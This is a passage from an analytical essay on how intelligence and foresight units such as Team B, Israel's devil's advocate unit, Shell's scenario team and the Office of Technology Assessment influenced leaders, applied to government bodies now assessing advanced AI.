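Later evidence was much less favorable to Team B's own claims. Cahn, a former arms-control official under President Carter, compared several of them with what happened. Congress's auditors testified about submarines and other nuclear forces in *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1994). *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used Soviet archives to check American estimates of Soviet missiles.

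| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 |
| Missile accuracy | Official estimates had understated Soviet progress | American estimates had substantially overstated Soviet accuracy |
| Finding submarines | Soviet forces might already have working systems that did not rely on sound | Auditors saw no present or future technology that would expose American submarines |
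| Military spending | The civilian economy would not limit nuclear forces in the foreseeable future | Weapons purchases were almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |
| Nuclear war | Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win one | Archives suggest strategies based on retaliation |

Team B was right that the Soviet bomber force would grow, since it had only about twenty Backfires in 1976. A CIA official told Congress in 1983 that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat, but that does not prove that civilian needs held them down. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that, according to former officials, Soviet leaders had accepted by the late 1960s that nuclear forces served to deter. Retired officials have reasons to present themselves as peaceful, however. Podvig's evidence is stronger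 because it concerns the missiles, which could not have carried out a successful first strike whatever Soviet leaders wanted.

Accuracy mattered so much because small errors in estimating it produce large errors in estimating how many American missiles would survive. A common formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Suppose R is 300 metres and the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. An analyst who estimates C at 250 metres would expect the attack to destroy all but about 140 silos. If C is actually 400 metres, about 460 would survive.

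The panel's reasoning about submarines was also faulty. Team B knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find submarines, and found it hard to explain why no new system had appeared. It suggested that the Soviet navy might have deployed one unnoticed. That was possible, but finding no evidence of a system should make its existence seem less likely. If analysts start with a 20 percent chance that the system exists, and would miss a real one half the time, finding nothing should lower their estimate to 11 percent. An AI unit that looks for a rival laboratory's secret breakthrough and finds no sign of one should likewise lower its estimate that the breakthrough happened.

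In 1976 the intelligence agencies roughly doubled their estimates of Soviet military spending. Admirers of Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, credit him with seeing such a burden as a weakness. Team B, which Marshall had briefed, instead took the higher figure as further proof that the Soviet military would get whatever it asked for.

### Judging a panel by its procedure

The first official review of the Team B experiment praised its two technical panels, including the one on missile accuracy, which now looks like the worst part of the experiment. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result of the panel on objectives. It found the technical panels much more useful because their members and the agencies' analysts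 had listened to each other. But the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* reports that the accuracy panel's worst-case estimate skewed later CIA estimates in the same direction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, but the change made the CIA's estimates of missile accuracy worse.

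The committee had decided not to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who was defending Team B, objected that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. His objection has since become one of the better arguments against Team B.

Another senator, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, defended the choice of members. He argued that if the purpose was to find out why past estimates had been wrong, it made sense to appoint people who had disagreed with them. He added that in 1962 the right panel would have been sceptics of the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. This is a good argument for including critics, but the experiment had no panel to argue that the agencies had exaggerated the threat. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a leader benefits from advocates on both sides, but the agencies' analysts held a wide range of opinions, and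 some of those sent to debate Team B's well-known experts were fairly junior.

Team B also had more influence outside the official channel than through it. The New York Times reported its conclusions on the front page in December 1976, and three members took leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a stronger defence. Cahn says that officials in the new Carter administration paid the reports little attention, though Moynihan thought in 1978 that their argument had gone "from heresy to respectability". Members of the committee then took senior security posts under President Reagan, so people who held Team B's ideas were making the decisions and the ideas no longer needed a direct reporting line.

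Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first Secretary of Defense, later defended his department's exaggerated estimates: "You should always use a worst-case analysis in this business." A leader may sensibly prepare for something worse than the most likely outcome, but the adviser should not add a hidden safety margin to the estimate. If analysts expect 250 bombers and report 500 to be safe, a Secretary who doubles the figure again will prepare for 1,000. Similarly, Senator Gary Hart wrote in 1978 that estimates should give the director's best judgment of what was likely as well as what was possible.

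### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. The Agranat Commission investigated the intelligence failure, and on its recommendation the Israeli army set up a devil's advocate unit, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Unlike Team B, the unit is permanent. It belongs to military intelligence and questions the army's own assessments.

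The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit could also reach people far above his own commanders. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by Israel's Channel 12 that he warned four times in the three weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 that the group might soon start a confrontation. He wrote two of the warnings in late September to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. Wyss (2024) notes in *The October 7 Attack* that early claims that Israeli intelligence had received no warning were wrong.

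It is less clear what leaders did with the letters. The Prime Minister's Office said that Benjamin Netanyahu had received no warning of war in Gaza before 6:29 on the morning of the attack, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The office was responding to a story about a different warning, from the domestic security service, but its wording is broad enough to cover the letters. Both accounts could be true if an aide did not pass the letters on, or if the letters described something that the office did not count as war in Gaza. A unit that is allowed to write to a leader also needs a record of who read each letter.

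As reported, the warnings did not describe an invasion, so an army that expected a confrontation might have prepared for rockets and still left its border bases exposed. Israeli intelligence had obtained more specific evidence, a Hamas plan known as "Jericho Wall" to overrun communities and bases near Gaza. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that Netanyahu first heard of the plan in 2018. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in an intelligence unit wrote to senior officers that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel who received her warnings answered, "It sounds imaginary to me", according to the Institute for Defense Analyses.

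Nemeth's experiments favoured sincere dissent over assigned dissent, but the sergeant appears to have meant what she wrote, and she failed too. Her readers held an assumption that, according to the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, elected and unelected officials had shared for more than a decade. Israel had based policy on that assumption, so accepting her warning would have meant accepting that the policy had failed. Jones and Pinfold argue in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that the intelligence agencies deferred to the assumptions and priorities of the Prime Minister's Office.

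The unit's job of arguing the other side gave leaders another reason to discount its warnings. Suppose the chance of a major attack in any month is 1 percent, and the unit warns before 90 percent of attacks. If its job also leads it to warn in 30 percent of quiet months, a warning raises the chance of attack to only 3 percent. If it warns in 5 percent of quiet months, a warning raises the chance to 15 percent, which could justify moving troops. Four warnings in three weeks might have been routine or a sign of real alarm, and an outsider cannot tell which without a list of the unit's earlier warnings. The head of such a unit could help readers by stating separately what the unit has argued as an exercise and what its staff believe.

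The official inquiries do not explain why political leaders did or did not act. According to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025), the army published an internal review in February 2025. An external panel under the retired general Roni Numa then examined how the army had handled the Jericho Wall documents, but its mandate covered only military officials.

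### The CIA's Red Cell

George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, created the Red Cell the day after the 11 September 2001 attacks. According to the CIA's *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, it was a small group, made up mainly of the agency's own analysts, that first studied terrorist threats and later covered most regions and subjects. It challenged assumptions, offered alternative interpretations and wrote unusual scenarios. Time's *Failures of Intelligence* reports that Tenet feared he was not getting enough creativity from his staff.

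Some analysts from other agencies joined the cell temporarily, then returned to their usual work. Rotation spreads the habit of questioning assumptions and avoids a permanent staff of contrarians whom colleagues have learned to ignore. But analysts who expect to return may hesitate to embarrass the managers who will later decide their promotions.

Very little is public about how leaders used the cell's work, so its value is hard to judge. The cell outlasted the director who founded it, but an agency can keep a small, cheap office for years without acting on anything it writes. Accuracy is also a poor test of its scenarios, which are meant to widen a reader's view of what could happen. An evaluator could instead ask readers to estimate probabilities before and after reading a paper, and whether they changed any plan because of it. The cell already existed when the CIA wrongly judged that Iraq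 had chemical and biological weapons, so its existence did not prevent a serious shared mistake.

### Iraq

American intelligence agencies already had a way to disagree in writing. Hart explained in 1978 that any department taking part in a national estimate could dissent from all or part of it. Wallop complained that for years the dissents had appeared only in "little footnotes". In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but the United States still invaded Iraq in March 2003.

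Meanwhile, a group in the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, wrote its own assessment of the links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Eric Edelman, who later ran the office, said that Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had directed the work, according to The Washington Times (2007). The group therefore had the attention of the department's leaders from the start, but the evidence for a working alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda proved weak. An adviser with direct access to leaders can pass on mistakes as easily as insights.

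After two senators requested an investigation, the department's inspector general issued the *Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities* in February 2007. The inspector general found that the policy office's activities had been legal and authorised but that some might have been inappropriate, according to DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), a Pentagon news story. Feith called it "bizarre" to describe authorised work as inappropriate, Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* reports. But the two findings are compatible, because a Secretary can authorise work that is a bad idea. Edelman's defence addresses who approved the assessment but not whether it was sound.

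The inspector general's finding should not discourage leaders from asking for a second opinion, since the State Department's bureau was also giving one. A leader can guard against weak evidence by reading the alternative and official assessments side by side and reviewing the evidence for each disputed claim with both groups of analysts in the room. Such a review would also have brought the bureau's dissent up for discussion instead of leaving it for readers to find.

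The Iraq case is not wholly independent of Team B, because Wolfowitz had served on Team B's advisory panel in 1976. He may have learned there that official analysts miss threats, which was a fair reading of the 1960s estimates but a poor guide to Iraq. Contrarians can also have a prevailing view, and a unit whose members have spent their careers arguing that others underestimate danger will rarely conclude that a danger is smaller than expected.

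### What case histories leave out

People know about most of these cases because something went wrong or the participants fought in public. When a dissenting office persuades a leader to move troops and the enemy calls off its attack, there is no disaster to investigate.

Warnings that prevent attacks can greatly distort the record. Suppose a unit issues 100 warnings, ten of them about attacks that an enemy is really planning. Leaders act on half of the true warnings and half of the false ones, and the enemy abandons every attack that leaders have prepared for. The other five attacks happen, each after a warning that leaders ignored. Somebody who studied only those five attacks would conclude that leaders never listen, although they acted on half the warnings. A count of all 100 warnings would credit the unit with five correct ones instead of ten, because the five that prevented attacks would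 look like false alarms.

Investigators also find warnings because they look for them. In any large intelligence service, somebody will have predicted almost every disaster, along with many that never happened. Officers who leak documents afterwards are selective, and few will leak a warning that proved foolish. The reports about the devil's advocate unit in September 2023 may be accurate and still mislead readers about how good its warnings usually were.

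Leaders who rightly reject contrary advice also leave few records. Colby's 1975 refusal looks sensible now, at least on missile accuracy, but people remember it mainly because Bush reversed it a year later. If Bush had also refused, there would be no Team B to study, and nobody would count the decision as a success for the official analysts.

An AI laboratory can check some warnings more easily than an army can, even after acting on them. If an assessment unit warns that a new model could break into outside computer systems, and the chief executive adds safeguards, a year without break-ins does not show whether the warning was true. But the laboratory can run a copy of the model without the safeguards on an isolated network and see what it does. An army that sent troops to the border after a warning cannot go back and see whether the enemy would have attacked if the troops had stayed in barracks.

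## Civilian and corporate long-range units

The US Congress, the oil company Shell, the government of Singapore and the US Director of National Intelligence have all employed people to make long-range assessments. These groups have studied a wider range of subjects than units that study war, and much more of their work is public. Outsiders can read many of their predictions, but nobody appears to have scored any of these groups as carefully as Mandel and Barnes scored Canada's analysts.

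| Unit | What protected it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | A law, and a board with equal numbers from both parties | Congress, by withholding money |
| Shell's scenario team | Executives who found it useful | The company's top managers |
| Singapore's foresight units | Senior officials and a place in the Prime Minister's Office | The prime minister |
| Authors of Global Trends | Custom | The Director of National Intelligence |

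### Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. Such scientists are the biased advisers in Sobel and Crawford's model. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get advice of its own, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how it worked.

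A board of six senators and six House members, with three from each party in each chamber, governed the office. The chair alternated between the two chambers every two years. The board appointed the director for up to six years but could remove the director sooner. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Federal agencies had to supply information the office requested, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote.

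The office was much larger than the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Congress allowed it 143 employees for its last decade, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. Its staff defined a question, hired contractors, consulted outside experts and interest groups, and sent drafts to reviewers. The finished assessments set out options without recommending any. The office produced about 750 documents in just over two decades, including shorter papers and workshop proceedings.

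Its most disputed study appeared in 1984, the year after President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. In it, the physicist Ashton Carter, who became Secretary of Defense in 2015, concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of political bias and of revealing sensitive information. Experts at the missile-defence programme and at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned the study's accuracy. The office's director asked three analysts to review the study. They praised it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage replied that he had picked reviewers who were already unsympathetic to missile defence.

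The United States never built the shield Reagan described. This fits Carter's conclusion, though the end of the Cold War also removed much of the reason to build one. The study gave Congress what Bartlett had wanted, a technical judgment from someone who did not depend on the programme for money. It also made the office lasting enemies, and Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking it over missile defence in 1988. A director who expects a fight over a study could let a critic of the unit choose one of the reviewers, which would have answered Heritage's objection in advance.

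Republicans had a broader reason to distrust the office. Democrats controlled the House from the office's creation until 1995, so every House committee chair who could request a study was a Democrat. Even if each report was fair, the choice of subjects could still reflect one party's interests. The second director, Russell Peterson, tried to give the office its own agenda. According to *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia entry, his list of priorities ranged from space technology to the effects of technology on jobs and inflation. But he was seeking autonomy from the people who funded the office and could dismiss him.

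Supporters and opponents alike complained most often that the office was slow. Some reports took 18 months or more, so a committee that requested such a report on the first day of a two-year Congress would have had at most six months left to use it. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often came well after the decision. Another congressman, Rush Holt, answered that many were still useful years later, but that did not help members who had needed them for an earlier vote. Congress did not always have to wait for the final report, because the office gave testimony, briefings and interim papers while longer studies were under way.

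In 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising to shrink the government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the office was under threat, notes that its critics were repeating concerns raised before it was created. The main concern was duplication. Ron Packard, who managed the budget bill in the House, said the office had done a good job but other congressional agencies and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. A compromise would have moved most of the staff to the Congressional Research Service and cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million. It failed, partly because senators feared that a merger would harm the research service. The House had not formally appointed its members to the office's board that year, so the board, which was supposed to defend the office, was missing half its members.

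Congress closed the office without repealing the law that created it. The law still sets out the office's board, director and powers, but the office has had no money since February 1996. A law gives a unit little protection when the body it advises also sets its budget.

The claim of duplication has not held up well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, produced only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. The National Academies usually take two or three years to produce a report, according to NNCTA's *Current and Historical US Capabilities in Critical Technology Assessment*, so one of Packard's substitutes was slower than the office he called unnecessary. NNCTA, a network of researchers who want more technology assessment, concludes that nobody has rebuilt the office's capabilities. It has an interest in that conclusion, but GAO's modest output in those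 years supports it.

### How Shell builds a scenario

A scenario is a plausible account of how the future might unfold. In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised system for planning six years ahead, based mostly on the assumption that the future would resemble the past. That year it also assigned Ted Newland, an experienced employee, to think about the future. Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, joined the scenario work in London in 1971 and became its best-known practitioner.

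The group's first attempts were of little use. In France, Wack had produced four possible futures by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen its control of the oil market. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that this only restated uncertainties managers already knew about. He developed a better method in several steps.

The planners first separate what is already bound to happen from what is still open. Wack illustrated the first with heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which makes a flood downstream certain days before it arrives. They then study what each of the main actors wants. For oil, they asked how much each exporting country had in the ground and how much income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but more income than it could spend, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked large reserves. No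 country had both a strong reason to keep raising production and the reserves to do it. The planners inferred that exporters would eventually limit production and let prices rise, although most oil companies expected supply to grow with demand.

Next, the planners work out what would have to be true for managers' existing expectations to be right. Wack called one such story the "three miracles". Oil companies would have to make large discoveries in every promising region at once, exporters would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance of yielding enough oil. If there were four regions and their chances were independent, the chance of all four succeeding would be less than 1 percent.

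Finally, managers test their plans against the scenarios. In 1973 Wack's team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. An AI unit could do the same for a government preparing for AGI by 2029, by asking which preparations would still have been worth the money if AGI arrived in 2034 or 2044.

### What Wack told managers, and what they did

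In September 1972 Wack told Shell's top managers to expect a disruption of oil supplies, probably around 1975, when the companies' price agreement with the exporters was due for renegotiation. The 1973 scenarios treated the disruption as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how governments would respond. Wack's team warned exploration managers that they would lose most of their drilling concessions, and told refinery and tanker managers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut production and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled.

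The team was right about the direction and the exporters' motives, but its timing was about two years late and its prices were much too low. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, says he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that the actual rise was in line with his expectations. Other oil companies also warned governments of shortages.

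Shell (2013) claims in an anniversary book that the company's decision-makers were "mentally prepared for the worst" when the crisis came. Wack, however, found that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on them. He thought the 1973 scenarios worked better, but says the embargo convinced any managers who still had doubts. By then every oil company could see that the world had changed, so Shell's later decisions do not show how much the scenarios had contributed.

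Historians disagree about whether the scenarios influenced Shell's strategy. Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether they did, and sees them more as a story business schools tell. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, replies that Wack's papers show his forecasts did influence the company. For *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors. Both had worked for Shell, one of them on the scenario team, which makes their admission more persuasive. They do think narrower scenarios, about a single project or country, led directly to better decisions.

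One of the clearest cases of the group's influence was an expensive mistake. In a 1971 scenario, the group foresaw much more coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a new kind of nuclear reactor. Jimmy Davidson, then Shell's head of planning, later said that the group's work had "resulted directly" in Shell's coal and nuclear investments. Shell sold its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. An assessment of a unit's influence has to include bad decisions like this one. The group also seems to have prevented a mistake in 1975, when Jefferson persuaded Shell's chemicals planners that a rise in orders came from customers restocking and did not justify a large expansion.

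Wack did not rely only on evidence to change how managers thought. According to Turnbull, he and Newland took executives to a French monastery and deliberately frustrated them for four or five days, because they believed the tension would make the executives more receptive. Newland described the job as "trying to manipulate people into being open-minded". These methods may have helped when the planners were right, but they would have worked equally well for a flawed scenario. A leader who discovers the manipulation also has a reason to discount the next report.

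Shell also used scenarios to influence people outside the company. Before and during the crisis, its planners urged governments to save energy, partly because Shell feared that frightened governments would nationalise oil or interfere with its business. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that the scenarios helped to persuade Western governments that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. The warning about supply was sound, but the response Shell recommended also suited Shell. Governments that rely on AI companies' forecasts face the same problem, and need staff who can separate those forecasts from the companies' recommendations.

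Shell nearly closed its scenario team at least three times. Top managers largely ignored the team's work in the 1980s, when its scenarios dealt with large global changes and contained too little about the company. Kees van der Heijden, who took over in 1988, began interviewing executives about their concerns before writing anything. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, held more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each. In 1989 the team settled on two scenarios at a time, because managers who received three tended to treat the middle one as a forecast.

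Shell's planners resisted having their work scored for accuracy. When colleagues congratulated the team after the oil shock, one planner recalled telling them that the planners were their "personal trainers" and did not make forecasts. But Wack described the disruption as certain, which is a forecast with a probability close to 100 percent.

### Singapore's foresight units

Shell's method spread to governments, and Singapore adopted it more thoroughly than most. Its defence ministry was experimenting with scenarios by the early 1990s, and the Prime Minister's Office had its own scenario planners by the mid-1990s. In 2004, after the SARS epidemic, the government started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, in which analysts use software to search for early signs of threats. Analysts use horizon scanning to find developments that might matter and scenario planning to work out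 where they could lead.

The Centre for Strategic Futures followed in 2009. It is now part of the Strategy Group, the staff in the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates policy across ministries. This places the centre close to decisions, as Robert Gates favoured. It also carries the risk that worried Sherman Kent, because the centre ought to question the assumptions behind policies made by its own office.

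The centre's survival suggests that senior officials value it, but gives little evidence of whether it improved their decisions. The government has not published a list of forecasts that outsiders could score, or a comparison of decisions made with and without the centre's advice. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never had to win over a prime minister who distrusted its founders.

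### Global Trends

America's National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments drawing on all the country's intelligence agencies, published its first Global Trends report in 1997. New editions followed every four or five years, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead. The staff who wrote the reports eventually became the Strategic Futures Group, a small team inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

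Some of the warnings look accurate in hindsight. The 2008 edition said that a new respiratory illness could cause a pandemic by 2025 and named China as one place it might start. The 2017 edition described a hypothetical pandemic in 2023. Covid-19 emerged in China in late 2019. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar cites pandemics and increased migration as possibilities the series identified early. But the reports gave no probabilities for them, and disease experts had given similar warnings since SARS. Despite the warnings, the United States was poorly prepared for Covid-19 in 2020.

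More definite forecasts are easier to judge, though the verdict can depend on the measure used. The 2012 edition forecast that China's economy would become the world's largest a few years before 2030. At market exchange rates, China's economy is still well behind America's, so the forecast will probably fail. Adjusted for local prices, it had already overtaken America's by the late 2010s.

The series' forecasts about AI were too vague to test. The 2021 edition forecast that by 2040 AI would improve almost every part of life, from health care to crop yields. That could prove true whether AI remains a useful tool or replaces most workers, and a leader would need to prepare very differently for those two outcomes. The council commissioned an academic review of its first four editions before publishing the fifth, but reviewing them for blind spots and biases is not a substitute for scoring the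 accuracy of their forecasts.

On 20 August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that her office (ODNI) had already shrunk from nearly 2,000 employees to about 1,500 since February, and would fall to about 1,300. Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for closing the group, because ODNI's *Fact Sheet* estimates the savings from cutting or merging several other units but not from closing this one.

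It accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. Gabbard's staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 Global Trends report and decided that it broke professional standards and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Broken standards would be a good reason to reject a draft, and the office could have supported that charge by publishing the passages it objected to. A conflict with the president's priorities is not evidence that the draft was inaccurate. Former officials told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Without the draft, outsiders cannot tell whether its writers' politics affected the analysis.

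The timing of the series made it vulnerable. New editions usually came out around the start of a presidential term, so the staff did much of the work under one president and delivered it to the next, whose appointees could easily suspect that it reflected the previous president's views. A group that also published dated forecasts every year would have had a track record to cite when Gabbard questioned its standards.

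In the same reorganisation, Gabbard told IARPA, the agency that had sponsored the forecasting tournaments, to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant. Her office gave up its main long-range publication and made its research agency less likely to find out how to write a better one.

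## Government bodies that now assess advanced AI

Several governments have bodies that study advanced AI, but none of the prominent ones is strictly an assessment unit. In the United States, a Pentagon committee and a White House task force are supposed to both assess AI and make policy on it. A centre in the Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute mainly test models. Two international groups of scientists summarise research for many governments.

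| Body | Who receives its findings | How long it lasts | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee (US) | Congress, from the Deputy Secretary of Defense | Until 31 December 2027 | No special right |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | The President and his chief of staff | 120 days, unless extended | No known right |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed (US) | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | No fixed end | By agreement with companies |
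| AI Security Institute (UK) | Ministers, through a government department | No fixed end | By agreement with companies |
| International AI Safety Report | Participating governments and the public | New editions about once a year | None |
| UN scientific panel | UN member states and the public | Members serve three-year terms | None |

### A committee of senior officials

The Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee has the most explicitly long-range task of the six. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to create it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including AGI. It must study where models, chips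 and computing infrastructure are heading, and whether America's rivals are pursuing AGI. It must also work out how commanders could still override AI systems in the armed forces' networks, what the department will have to spend, and how it could defend itself against a rival's AI.

Some of these duties amount to net assessment, because they require the committee to compare American prospects with rivals' over several time horizons. But the committee must also write the policy and strategy that the comparison is meant to inform. If it concludes in 2026 that the Pentagon should adopt AI quickly, the same people will have to judge in 2027 whether that was a mistake.

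DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes the committee's members as "top brass". The law names 13 posts. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, whose other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of buying weapons, research, intelligence and the budget. Nearly all run programmes that might be criticised in a frank assessment. The list does not include the head of the Office of Net Assessment, which the Pentagon had brought back in a smaller form two months before the law passed, but the Secretary may add other parts of the department.

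Together, the members of such a committee can see almost everything the Pentagon knows about AI, and they can act on their findings without first persuading anyone else to read them. This arrangement meets Robert Gates's wish for analysts to work close to policymakers. But it is hard to get an unwelcome finding into the report. Suppose a draft predicts that a rival will gain more from AI than the United States by 2030, and each of the 13 officials independently has a 10 percent chance of insisting that the sentence come out. If any one official can remove it, the sentence has about a 25 percent chance of surviving. The law does not require the members to agree, so the chairs could print dissents instead, as American intelligence agencies do in their national estimates.

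Section 1535 provides no staff or budget, so the members' own offices would probably have to do the analysis. It requires the committee to meet at least every three months. A committee formed on the last permitted day, 1 April 2026, could hold as few as three meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by nearly 70 percent between quarterly meetings.

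The Deputy Secretary must send the report to Congress's defence committees and publish everything except a classified annex, so in practice an official who helps run the department will have final control over the text. Publication offers some protection because outsiders can compare the report's forecasts with events. But the committee's legal authority expires on 31 December 2027, so its members will not have to answer as a group for what they wrote about 2030. They could partly make up for this by including some forecasts that come due before then.

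The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it formed the committee by the deadline, or that the committee has met. Serving officials can meet without telling the public, so the department may still have complied with the law. But there is no publicly known decision that the committee has influenced, and Congress set no penalty for missing the deadline.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), a CNN article carried by WSVN. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Three officials serve under him: Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office;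 and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

The Super Intelligence Force's reporting line is about as short as a government body's can be. That matters less than it did for the Office of Net Assessment, because the Force's members are powerful officials with programmes and policies to defend. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among them. An analyst in one of their departments who had bad news about AI would still have to report it through them.

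The administration did not publish the Force's charter, but Politico obtained a copy. According to N1's Croatian-language article *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, the charter says the Force is to propose ways for government and industry to prepare for and respond to AI threats. The Force will cover finance, energy, transport, farming and the emergency services, and pay particular attention to biological threats and the water supply. It must also write a report on the risks of AI, including risks to civil liberties, and on the possible consequences of regulating AI too heavily. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government.

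These questions are mostly about present dangers. A 120-day inquiry can describe how an AI agent might damage a water system this winter. It could in principle also make forecasts for 2030, but nobody will be left in the Force to revise them. Clayton's office would once have been well suited to continue the work, but in 2025 his predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, eliminated its long-range group, which wrote Global Trends.

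The Force first met on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that it set up three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, which is to design a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks and other failures. Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. The White House said that the meeting formally established the group for 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend its life or hand its functions to an agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by authority from Congress. She is right that a single official can decide whether the Force continues, but the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment shows that Congress's approval would not guarantee its survival either.

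### Who will write the assessment

NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force will commission a study of AI's risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who serves on the council and was the administration's chief AI adviser until March 2026, will lead the study. It is to cover computer security, biological threats and "model control and accountability". Sacks knows the industry and has the President's trust, so senior leaders are likely to read what he writes. However, he will be judging, in part, the results of policies he helped to make.

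Trump has publicly called fears about AI a "hoax" and rejected pleas for more regulation, and the council discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Because the council's members already know the President's opinion, they may feel even more pressure to agree than Prendergast's yes-men, who had to guess their supervisor's.

A reader can allow for this by giving some conclusions more weight than others. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a law requiring laboratories to report breaches would be worthwhile. A panel that wants to please the President might recommend the law 30 percent of the time if it is worthwhile and 5 percent of the time if it is not. A recommendation against the law should then lower the observer's estimate only from 30 to 24 percent, while a recommendation in favour should raise it to 72 percent. If the Force recommends a reporting law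 and Trump supports it, that will be fairly good evidence that its advice changed a decision. A report opposing new rules will be much harder to interpret, since Trump opposed them before he created the Force.

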